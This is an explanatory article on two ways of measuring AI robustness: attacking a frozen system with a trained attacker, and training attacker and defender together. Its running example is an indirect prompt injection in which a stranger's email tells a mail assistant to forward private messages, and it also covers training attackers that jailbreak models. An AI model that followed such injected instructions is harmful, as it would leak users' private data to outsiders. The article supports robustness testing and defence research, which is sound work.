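# Testing a fixed AI system with a trained attacker, and training attacker and defender together: what each can establish about robustness

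## The two kinds of experiment and the terms they use

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. People who build or audit AI systems study it with two procedures. An evaluator can freeze a finished system and search for inputs that defeat it. Or a developer can train the system and its opponent together, each learning from the other's latest moves, in the hope of producing a system that is hard to defeat. Both procedures involve an attacker and a defender and produce a success rate for the attacker, so it is easy to interpret the number from one as if it came from the other.

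### One email assistant, two experiments

Suppose an assistant built on a large language model can read a user's mailbox and send mail. The user asks it to summarize the unread messages, one of which is from a stranger and tells the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email in the same stream of text, and current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains for Google's Gemini models. If the assistant forwards the messages, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that the system reads on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes nearly the same case for a browser agent,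 with tax documents as the target.

The defender is the assistant together with any filters around it. The attacker tries to cause the failure and can be a person, a search program, or a second language model trained for the job.

In the frozen-defender experiment, the assistant's weights and rules stay fixed. The attacker proposes an email, the evaluator runs the assistant on it, a program checks whether the forbidden message went out, and the attacker uses the result to make the next proposal. Shi and colleagues optimise the injected text this way over a set of invented conversations, then score it on other conversations, because a real attacker would not know in advance which private data the assistant holds. Their search changes the text of the attack. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead update the weights of an attacking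 language model against a frozen defender. They study jailbreaks, in which the user tries to draw out content that the model should refuse. The term "training an attacker" is used loosely for both methods.

In the other kind of experiment, the defender also learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OpenAI. The attacker receives a goal and a place to insert text, such as the body of an email. It tries candidate attacks on the defender and submits one. The attacker is rewarded if the attack is valid and works, the defender is rewarded if it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task, and the training algorithm updates both models. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead train one model for a number of steps while the other stays fixed, then switch. Joint adversarial training is any procedure that changes both sides, at once or in turns.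 Self-play is training a model against copies of itself or against an opponent that is also learning.

A test differs from joint training in that the attacker's findings are never used to change the defender whose robustness the evaluator reports. Freezing the defender is not enough to make an experiment a test, because alternating training also freezes the defender for part of the run.

### What the attacker may do, and how to count successes

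A threat model is the stated set of limits on what the attacker may know, change, query and aim for. In the threat model of Wallace and colleagues, the attacker can alter one tool response, or a few unprivileged files, and can query the defender a limited number of times. It usually sees the user's latest message, and after a query it sometimes sees everything the defender did. It cannot alter privileged files such as the user's standing instructions. A claim of robustness means little unless the threat model is stated, because an assistant might withstand every email a stranger could write and still fail against someone with access to those files.

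In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) had to make the same decisions for human attackers in a public contest against a simulated email assistant. They told participants how the assistant retrieved mail, what counted as success and how each defence worked. They withheld the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the exact markers around untrusted text, and the names of the mail tool and its arguments. Participants could not read the assistant's output, but they learned which objectives each submission had met.

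Papers differ somewhat in how they label an attacker's access to the model itself, so the list of what the attacker can do is a safer guide than the label. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish white-box access, where the attacker can inspect weights and compute gradients, from two kinds of black-box access, one where the attacker sees output probabilities and one where it sees only generated text. Shi and colleagues call access to probabilities "graybox". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use the term in roughly the same way, for an attacker that can run the opposing Go program's neural network on any input but cannot read its weights.

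The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, for a stated number of attempts. Researchers can define each part of this measure differently. Abdelnabi and colleagues count an email as successful only if it reaches the model, gets past the defences and triggers the mail tool with the right address and content. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a classifier to judge whether a reply is harmful, so the classifier's errors affect the score.

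The denominator also varies. Shi and colleagues take the single best injected text and report the share of unseen conversations in which it works. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as lost if any of the attacker's attempts succeeds. The difference can be large, because an attack that works on 5% of independent tries works at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time.

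### The vocabulary of games

The remaining terms come from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain them. A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation, and it may include chance. A payoff is the number a player receives at the end of the game, in this example 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is called zero-sum.

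Suppose the defender in a game of rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The attacker's best response, the strategy that does best against this one defender, is paper, and the defender loses one point every round. If the defender instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper is still the best response. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the defender loses a quarter of a point per round on average. Every attacker strategy averages zero against a defender that picks each move a third of the time, and the attacker can average more than zero against any other mix.

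That zero is the game value, the result when both sides play optimally. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) set out the standard definition of exploitability in *Approximate Exploitability*. In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest result one player can guarantee equals the lowest result the opponent can hold that player to. A defender's exploitability is how far its result against a best response falls below the game value. It is 1 for the defender that always plays rock, a quarter for the one that favours rock, and zero for the even mixture.

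A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the pair in which both players choose evenly at random among the three moves. Unlike equilibrium, a worst case is a property of a single strategy, and a defender's score against one attacker may not reveal it. For example, a defender that always plays rock averages zero, the game value, against an attacker that mixes evenly. The score doesn't show the defender's weakness because the attacker isn't playing the best response, which is to always play paper. In large games nobody can compute the true best response, so evaluators use a learned one, the strongest attacker that a particular optimisation found.

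These terms fit the email assistant less well than they fit a card game or board game. A botched summary harms the user without benefiting the attacker, so the payoffs need not sum to zero. The training schemes reflect this. Wallace and colleagues reward the defender for completing the original task as well as for resisting attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers, since a defender could otherwise score well by refusing everything. An evaluator who counts only whether attacks succeed is in effect treating the game as zero-sum, and should also report how useful the assistant is.

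### Where the methods come from

Exploitability became a working measure in computer poker, where researchers build programs that approximate a Nash equilibrium and want to know how far off they are. In small variants, a computer can find the exact best response by going through the whole game. This is not possible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) therefore introduced Local Best Response, a look-ahead search that needs little computation and gives a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues replaced this poker-specific search with one that learns and works in other games. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a poker benchmark, includes a test that trains an agent by reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) against the fixed player under evaluation.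 Min-max training comes from image classification, where small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 paper Nasr and colleagues cite, put the search for the damaging change inside the training loop, where an inner step maximises the classifier's error and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial policies come from reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the attacker should be an ordinary player in the same environment as its victim, unable to tamper with what the victim observes. They worked with simulated robots, and Wang and colleagues applied the same threat model to Go.

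### Static tests, adaptive attacks and fresh attackers

A static test runs the defender against a fixed list of old attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, which helps explain why, according to *AutoPI* (2026), most published success rates for prompt injection still come from such lists. The result measures robustness only to that list. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, makes the same objection and calls the attack "frozen". This can confuse readers, because in the frozen-defender experiment "frozen" refers to the defender.

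An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has optimised for the defence under test. Shi and colleagues first optimise injected text against a Gemini model with no defence, then switch a defence on and replay the text. They class this as non-adaptive, even though an automated search produced the attacks. For the adaptive version, they run the search again with the defence in place. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They consider a stock attack algorithm, run unchanged with limited resources, too weak a test, and think a proper adaptive attacker should fit its method to the defence's design and use substantial resources.

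A fresh attacker is one that the evaluator trains after the defender is finished and that played no part in the defender's training. An attack can be adaptive without being fresh. OpenAI trained its model GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red to attack the trained model, letting it query the model and refine its attempts. Those attempts adapt to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 has already learned from this attacker's patterns of attack. The same evaluation includes attacks that people wrote for a 2025 contest, which come from outside the training loop but are static. The Gemini 2.5 evaluation by Shi and colleagues is an intermediate case, because they ran new searches against the fine-tuned model but used the same three search methods that had helped produce its training data.

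### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that an assistant "is robust" or that adversarial training "works" may be talking about how bad the worst case of that particular system is, whether anybody could build a better one, or whether a given training procedure produces robust systems. These questions call for different evidence.

The worst case is defined for one finished assistant under one threat model. The frozen-defender experiment addresses it directly by searching for the attacker's best response. The search may miss the strongest attack, so the measured success rate estimates a minimum for the true worst case. In joint training, by contrast, the attacker and defender both change, so a fall in the logged success rate may mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has got stuck.

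Whether a better assistant is possible depends on defenders that nobody has tested yet. In rock-paper-scissors, the game value is known to be 0, so a defender that always plays rock and loses 1 could do better. No one has computed a game value for email assistants. If an attack works on nine mailboxes out of ten, the developer may have overlooked a good defence, or there may be no useful assistant that does much better. Joint training can show that a better assistant exists by producing one that is just as useful and more robust when an evaluator freezes it and attacks it under the same threat model. Failing to produce one doesn't show that none exists.

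A claim about a training procedure covers all the systems that the procedure would produce from different starting models and random seeds, and one robust defender is only one of those systems. Two learners can also keep beating each other without either becoming harder to beat. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each switch to the best response to the other's last move, play cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each strategy is as exploitable as the one before. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of cycle as a known reason why self-play may fail to converge.

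To test the joint training procedure, a researcher has to combine the two experiments: run the joint training several times, freeze each resulting defender, train a fresh attacker against each on the same budget, and compare the scores with those of defenders trained another way. This takes a lot of compute for frontier models. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red used roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, and getting useful statistics could mean repeating a run of that size half a dozen times.

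## What an attacker's score says about the worst case and about equilibrium

A small game with two defences and three attacks shows how much an evaluator can learn about the worst case from an attacker's score. It also shows what else the evaluator must know before claiming that a better defender is possible or that training has reached an equilibrium.

### Two defences and three attacks

Suppose the developer of the email assistant can choose between two defences, D1 and D2, and the threat model allows only three attacks, A1, A2 and A3. The table gives each attack's probability of success. In the last two rows, the assistant picks a defence at random for each email, so the success rates are weighted averages of those for D1 and D2.

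| Defender | A1 | A2 | A3 | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Half-and-half mixture (D1 half the time) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Three-quarters mixture (D1 three quarters of the time) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

In this section, s(d, a) is the probability that attack a succeeds against defender d. The worst-case attack success, W(d), is the highest such probability over all the attacks in the threat model. Of the two single defences, D1 has the better worst case, with an attack success of 0.5 compared with 0.7 for the other.

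The assistant can do better by mixing D1 and D2. If it uses D1 a share p of the time, A2 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.4p and A3 with probability 0.7 − 0.4p. Both succeed with probability 0.4 at p = 3/4. A higher share makes A2 more successful, and a lower share makes A3 more successful, so 3/4 is the best choice. The attacker can also guarantee 0.4 by tossing a coin between A2 and A3, which averages 0.5 and 0.3 against D1, and 0.1 and 0.7 against D2. The game value, v*, is therefore 0.4. An optimal attacker never uses A1 because A3 does better against both defences. The last column gives each defender's exploitability, W(d) − v*.

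### What a successful attack proves

W(d) is a maximum, so W(d) ≥ s(d, a) for any attack a that an evaluator finds. The difference W(d) − s(d, a) is the attacker's optimisation error. An evaluator who tries A1 and A3 on D1 and never thinks of A2 reports 0.3. The true worst case is 0.5, so the optimisation error is 0.2, but the evaluator cannot work that out from the results.

Running the same attacks on more test cases doesn't reduce this error. With 10,000 mailboxes, the evaluator could estimate A3's success rate to within about 0.01, but the estimate would still be 0.2 below the worst case. For tasks with a fixed set of outputs, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes the attack success rate as a consistent estimator of vulnerability (it approaches the true figure as the data grow), but only for the fixed family of attacks that the evaluator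 used.

The bound also depends on correct scoring. A judge that counts harmless replies as harmful can push the measured rate above W(d). Luck in a small sample can do the same, especially if the evaluator tries many attacks and reports the best one's score on the same cases used to pick it.

Lower bounds on the worst cases of two defenders are not enough to rank them. Suppose an attacker has learned A1 and A2 but not A3. Its best score is 0.3 against the half-and-half mixture and 0.4 against the three-quarters mixture, so the evaluator recommends half and half. But the half-and-half mixture has a true worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the three-quarters mixture.

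### Exploitability and NashConv

Making a claim about exploitability also requires knowing v*. If an attack succeeds against D1 half the time, D1's exploitability is at least 0.5 − v*, which is 0.1 in this game. If the developer had overlooked a perfect defence, v* would be 0 and the same test result would mean an exploitability of at least 0.5.

In some games, v* follows from symmetry. If two players draw lots for who starts, neither has an advantage under optimal play, so each can expect an even result. The email assistant and its attacker have different roles, so symmetry doesn't determine v* for them. The developer could put an upper limit on v* by finding a defender whose worst case is provably low. A rival assistant that has only survived a learned attack doesn't provide such a limit, since its true worst case may be higher than the score that attack achieved.

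NashConv avoids the need for v* by measuring a pair of strategies. It is the amount that the attacker could gain by switching to a best response while the defender stays put, plus the amount that the defender could gain by switching while the attacker stays put. Write L(a) for the lowest success rate to which any defender can hold attacker a. The attacker could gain W(d) − s(d, a) and the defender could gain s(d, a) − L(a), so

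NashConv(d, a) = W(d) − L(a).

The pair's own success rate cancels out of NashConv, and the game value v* never appears in it. This helps because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, computing v* is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) notes that NashConv is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the duality gap in optimisation.

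The game value v* lies between L(a) and W(d), so NashConv is the sum of the defender's exploitability, W(d) − v*, and the attacker's, v* − L(a). An exact NashConv of 0.02 means neither side is more than 0.02 away from optimal. Papers define "exploitability" differently. Martin and Sandholm use it to mean NashConv, whereas Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, so a pair with an exploitability of 0.2 under the first definition has 0.1 under the second.

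In a large game, the evaluator would have to estimate NashConv by training a new attacker against the frozen defender and a new defender against the frozen attacker. A learned attacker can only understate W(d) and a learned defender can only overstate L(a), and both errors lower the estimate. An estimate near zero may therefore occur because neither training run found a strong opponent.

### When training never meets an attack

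Suppose the developer trains attacker and defender together and the attacker never produces A3. Without A3, A1 does as well against D2 as A2 does against D1. If training settles, it settles on the half-and-half mixture. A1 and A2 then each succeed with probability 0.3, and neither side can gain by switching to another strategy seen in training. NashConv over those strategies is zero, and the training log shows an attack success rate of 0.3.

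A3 succeeds against this mixture with probability 0.5. The mixture's worst case is no better than D1's, so the developer could have skipped the training and used D1. At the end of training, the attacker chooses A1 or A2 with equal probability, and the lowest success probability a defender can hold it to is 0.3. NashConv over the whole game is therefore 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. To discover the problem, an evaluator would have to freeze the mixture and find A3, probably with an attacker that explores differently from the one in training.

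The evaluator who missed A2 while testing D1 also reported 0.3 for a defender whose worst case was 0.5. That mistake didn't change D1, but in joint training a missing attack changes the defender too. If training had started from the three-quarters mixture, an attacker that knew only A1 and A2 would have pushed the defender towards an even mixture. The logged success rate would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.3 while the true worst case rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

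Both reported scores of 0.3 are below the game value v*, but the true worst case is always at least v*. An evaluator who knew v* would therefore see that the attacker had missed a stronger attack. This check works in symmetric games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an attacker can break even by copying the defender's strategy, so one that loses on average can't have found the best response. For the email assistant, v* is unknown, so the evaluator can't make this check, and a score of 0.3 looks reassuring.

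### Which claims about equilibrium follow

A successful test finds an attack that does well against the defender. Even if that attack is a best response to the defender, the pair is generally not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would also have to be a best response to the attack. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) includes both conditions in its definition of a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither side randomises.

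The table has no such equilibrium. A2 is the best response to D1, but a developer who expects A2 would switch to D2, which cuts the success rate from 0.5 to 0.1. The attacker would then switch to A3, raising the rate to 0.7. The developer would go back to D1, cutting the rate to 0.3, and the attacker would go back to A2.

The same thing happens in Go. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that wins more than 97% of its games against the program KataGo, at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so KataGo would do far better against it by playing like an amateur. The two are therefore far from equilibrium. The win rate shows that KataGo's worst case is very bad, but not how two optimal players would fare.

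An attacker at equilibrium can also miss a defender's weakness, as the evenly mixing player did in rock-paper-scissors. The coin toss between A2 and A3 gives both D2 and the three-quarters mixture a score of 0.4, although D2's worst case is 0.7.

Timbers and colleagues observed this in small card and dice games, where they could compute exact best responses. They matched a player very close to equilibrium against a highly exploitable one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The near-equilibrium player won only 30% of the possible reward in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice. If joint training works as intended, its attacker could have the same limitation. This is a reason to test the defender with a newly trained attacker.

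If a defender's exploitability is computed exactly and is near zero, its worst case is close to optimal. For example, if W(d) − v* is 0.01, no defender in the game has a worst case more than 0.01 lower. This holds whichever attacker the defender trained with. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, so a defender from one equilibrium is also in equilibrium with the attacker from any other, with the same payoffs.

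However, an optimal defender can still be unsafe. The three-quarters mixture has zero exploitability, but the best attacks against it succeed 40% of the time.

### Who has to commit first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees that strategy before responding. Korzhyk and colleagues describe software that uses this model to randomise police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The model treats the attacker as someone who watches the airport before choosing a target, and who therefore knows how likely each patrol is but not where today's patrol will be.

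In a frozen test, the attacker is the follower in such a game, because the developer has already fixed a complete rule for how the assistant responds to every possible email, and the attacker chooses an email with that rule in place. This is true even though the attacker writes first in any single conversation. The follower also needs less information than the leader. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that the attacker only needs to know the defender's strategy, whereas the defender has to know what the attacker wants in order to commit well.

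The follower's result does not show that the leader committed well. An evaluator who tests D2 finds A3 and reports 0.7, but no amount of testing D2 would reveal that the developer had a defender with a worst case of 0.4 available. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions agree in finite two-player zero-sum games. A developer who commits to the three-quarters mixture therefore loses nothing by going first, but the evaluator has to look at other defenders to find out whether the developer made that choice.

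The two solutions agree because both sides can randomise. If each must pick a single option, the order matters. If the developer goes first, it picks D1, the attacker replies with A2, and the attacker gets 0.5. If the attacker goes first, it picks A3, the developer replies with D1, and the attacker gets 0.3. When both sides can randomise, the attacker gets 0.4 in either order.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for classifiers. If both sides can randomise, and under some technical conditions on the loss, the value of the game is the same whichever side goes first. In the paper's example, the data lie on a line, with half of them negatives at 0, a quarter positives at −1, and a quarter positives at 1. The attacker may move each point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 as positive,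 and the other labels everything above 1/2 as positive. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attacker and on all of it with one.

A classifier that picks between the two rules by coin toss is wrong only three quarters of the time, because the attacker has to guess which way to move the negatives. If the attacker commits to always moving them the same way, the classifier can choose the rule that gets them right and cut its error rate to one half. The error rates of 1/2, 3/4 and 1 correspond to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the email example.

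Meunier and colleagues also show that against a fixed defender, even one that randomises, some single attack always does at least as well as any mixture of attacks. In the table, for example, A2 alone reaches 0.4 against the three-quarters mixture. An evaluator testing a frozen system can therefore look for one best attack on each test case and ignore mixtures of attacks.

A good mixture of defences can be harder to find. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that two of the general algorithms for finding mixed equilibria have to store every past strategy of both players, which is impractical with medium or large datasets.

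A mixture also protects the assistant only if the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which defence is in use. If an error message reveals which defence was drawn, the attacker can send A2 when D1 is active and A3 when D2 is active. Against the three-quarters mixture, this succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55, so the developer would be better off using D1 alone.

Repeated attempts can remove the benefit of mixing defences even when the attacker can't see which defence was drawn. Suppose each number in the first two rows of the table is the share of mailboxes in which that attack always works against that defence. Against D1 alone, an attacker can resend A2 as often as it likes and succeed in only half the mailboxes. But if the assistant draws a defence afresh for every email, an attacker who keeps resending A3 will eventually face D2 in every mailbox, so the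 success rate against the three-quarters mixture climbs from 0.4 to at least 0.7.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in image classifiers. A randomised classifier gives the attacker a new chance on every try, so the probability of at least one success grows with repeated tries, as in the earlier example of ten independent tries. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic version of the same classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

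They compared randomised smoothing, a defence in which the classifier labels noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label, with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The randomised version was less robust to a persistent attacker at every setting they tried, including the 100 noisy copies that the defence's inventors used.

These results don't contradict the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, in which the attacker gets one attempt and can't see the random draw. Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker that optimises its input, with somewhat varied results. For randomised smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the classifier voted over around five copies. For a defence that cleans up images with a diffusion model, the fixed version kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for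 the random original. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%.

A language model that samples its replies is a randomised defender too. The highest success rate an attacker can achieve against it may be much lower with one attempt than with a hundred.

### When the defender must also be useful

So far, we have assumed that the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use this assumption in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* to argue that the endpoint of joint training is a fully safe model. In their game, one language model plays both attacker and defender. A reward model gives each reply −1 if it is unsafe and a score of at least 0 if it is safe. According to their theorem, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium.

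To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would bring the defender's payoff down to −1. But a defender that refuses every request scores at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

Applying the same argument to the email example would mean adding a third defence, D0, that refuses every request and defeats every attack. The game value would drop from 0.4 to 0, and D1's exploitability would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, although D1 would be no easier to attack than before. The safety guarantee depends entirely on D0 being available. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one.

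*MAGIC* (2026) raises a different objection, that when the defender samples its replies at random, the theorem covers only their average score. A defender that scores −1 half the time and 1 otherwise averages 0 and meets the condition, even though half of its replies are unsafe. For a sequential version of the game, *MAGIC* claims a stronger theorem, in which every reply the equilibrium defender could produce is safe.

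Nobody would deploy D0, and Liu and colleagues do not train towards it. In practice they penalise the defender for refusing harmless requests and reward the attacker for provoking such refusals. For the theorem, they treat the extra requirements as limits on which strategies the players may use, including that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they say that the theorem then applies as before.

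However, the always-refusing defender in the proof violates this limit. The proof seems to need a substitute that refuses every harmful prompt, however well disguised, and answers the harmless ones. If no available defender can do this, even an equilibrium defender may sometimes give an unsafe reply.

Limiting the choice to defenders that are useful enough to deploy is still a sensible way to handle usefulness. The game stays zero-sum, and v* becomes the best worst case among those defenders. v* then depends on how much usefulness the developer demands, so anyone who quotes an exploitability figure should state that requirement.

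Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give the attacker and defender separate goals instead. They argue that rewarding the attacker for whatever hurts the defender lets it win too easily by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They reward their attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Gibberish earns neither side a reward, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

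The bound W(d) ≥ s(d, a) still holds when the game is not zero-sum, because it concerns only how often attacks succeed against one defender. The conclusions about equilibrium are less secure, because such a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs for the defender, and then there is no single v* from which to measure exploitability.

Going first can also change the result. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader has two options, one of which is worse than the other whatever the follower does. If both players move at once, the leader never uses the worse option and gets a payoff of 1. If the leader instead commits first to a coin toss between the two, the follower is indifferent between its two replies. If the follower then picks the reply that is better for the leader, the leader gets 2.5.

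Minimising the attacker's payoff is also no longer the same as protecting the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues describe one guard and three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker but not equally important to the defender. To minimise the attacker's payoff, the guard should spend a third of the time at each target. To maximise the defender's guaranteed payoff, the shares should be 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Attack success rates have a similar limitation when some leaked emails would do far more damage than others.

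These differences don't appear in every game. Korzhyk and colleagues identify a large class of security games in which the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker can observe its strategy. The result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

Paulus and colleagues penalise both models for drifting away from a reference model, partly to keep the attacks in readable language. The attacker at equilibrium is therefore the best one when that penalty is counted. An evaluator whose attacker has no such penalty may find attacks that succeed more often, even if training did reach the equilibrium.

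### When every imperfect player is fully exploitable

In some games, exploitability is well defined but almost uninformative. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess programs, a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play and another that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, although the first is clearly the better player.

This happens because chess has no hidden information and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who has found one winning line can repeat it in every game, so a single mistake that the opponent can force and turn into a win makes the worst-case loss rate 100%. In poker, by contrast, a mistake usually loses some chips on some hands, so exploitability can distinguish a slightly flawed player from a terrible one.

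Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training the attacker needs. They trained attackers against their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In Go, the attacker found a highly effective exploit no matter how much search they allowed the program on each move, but it took significantly longer when the program searched more.

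In chess, the attacker could exploit a version of the program from 50,000 steps into training but none from 100,000 steps or later. The researchers think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. This makes the result hard to interpret. A program can be difficult to exploit because its mistakes are rare or because this kind of attacker gets no useful feedback from losing.

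Wang and colleagues likewise report the attacker's training and running time alongside its win rate. Without a limit on computing power, a researcher could "attack" a Go program simply by training a stronger one. Training their attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker also loses to amateurs, so it must be winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better.

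The effort needed to find an exploit depends on the attack method as well as the defender, so a better algorithm can lower it. This measure is still useful for comparing defenders under the same method. Language models may need a similar measure if the threat model doesn't limit attempts. If some text would defeat the assistant in almost every mailbox, W(d) is close to 1 for both careful and careless assistants. Limiting queries or computing power makes the comparison meaningful again, and W(d) then represents the worst case within that limit.

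## How and why evaluators train an attacker against a fixed system

An attacker's score is a poor estimate of the defender's worst-case performance unless the attacker is close to a best response. Evaluators freeze the defender mainly because this makes a best response easier to find. They also freeze it for practical reasons related to how developers release systems and how researchers report results, though all of these reasons have limits.

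### Why evaluators freeze the defender

The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. To an attacker, this player is like a slot machine with three levers, one for each move. The attacker's average score per round is 0 with rock, 1/4 with paper, and -1/4 with scissors. After trying each move a few hundred times, the attacker will almost certainly know that paper is best. If the defender were learning too, it would play less rock as the attacker played more paper, and the attacker's old averages would go out of date.

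Gleave and colleagues make the same point formally in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), for games with many steps. The next state of such a game depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the defender's action b. If the defender picks b with fixed probabilities π(b | s), the attacker faces

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T gives the probability of each next state under the rules of the game. P stays the same throughout the attacker's training, so the two-player game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard single-player problem in reinforcement learning. Timbers and colleagues point out that an optimal strategy for this single-player problem is exactly a best response to the frozen defender.

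This tells the evaluator what to look for, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find it. In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker can't see inside the defender, so even if it knows the rules of the game, it doesn't know P and has to learn by trial and error. P stays fixed only if the defender starts each attempt in the same condition. An email assistant that remembers past conversations may respond differently to the same email a day later, even with frozen weights. The evaluator should reset the memory between attempts or treat it as part of the state.

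Freezing the system's weights also matches how developers usually release systems. Gleave and colleagues describe a pre-trained model with static weights as the common case and give autonomous vehicles as an example. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) follows this reasoning in a driving simulation. The driving agents first learn without an adversary, and then their weights stay fixed, as they would on the road, while an adversarial agent learns to make them fail. Freezing is less realistic if the developer keeps patching the system, because the measured success rate applies only to the version tested.

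Training the attacker after the system is fixed is also realistic, since real attackers usually act after the release and can study the finished product. But they may have less access than the evaluator. Timbers and colleagues note that if adversaries can't realistically probe a system, its developer may reasonably give more weight to its performance against ordinary opponents.

Another advantage of testing a fixed system is that the result applies to one named system, so other people can repeat the test. In joint training, a logged success rate applies to a particular pair of models at one moment in a run. Repeating a test on a fixed system still requires an exact copy of the defender, which may be hard to get. Timbers and colleagues wanted to test Slumbot, a strong 2016 poker program that earlier researchers had attacked. Slumbot's author gave them the original data files, but they had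 to run these with newer code and a configuration that he thought was the closest match. Their score and the earlier one may therefore come from slightly different versions of Slumbot.

Finally, the evaluator can use the whole computing budget for the attack. Timbers and colleagues used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games in each experiment and another 4 to train the attacker's network, and none of that computation went into improving the defender. But the evaluator may have to train the attacker again for every new version of the defender, because replaying the old attacks would be only a static test.

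### Setting up the test

The evaluator first records exactly what is under test, including the model version, its instructions and any filters, and writes down the threat model. The evaluator then decides how much access to give the attacker. In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker can observe an unlimited number of the defender's actions but none of its weights or internal activations. The poker methods described below also need the probability of each of the defender's actions in any situation. If a defender returns only actions, Timbers and colleagues suggest asking it the same question repeatedly to estimate the probabilities, or training a second model to imitate it. Either approach weakens the attack, but the attack's score is still a valid lower bound.

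An evaluator can reasonably give the search more access than a real attacker would have. If the search uses the model's weights to find a damaging email, a stranger could still have written that email, so it counts towards the worst case over all permitted emails. Whether a stranger would find it depends on how many queries and how much computing power they have.

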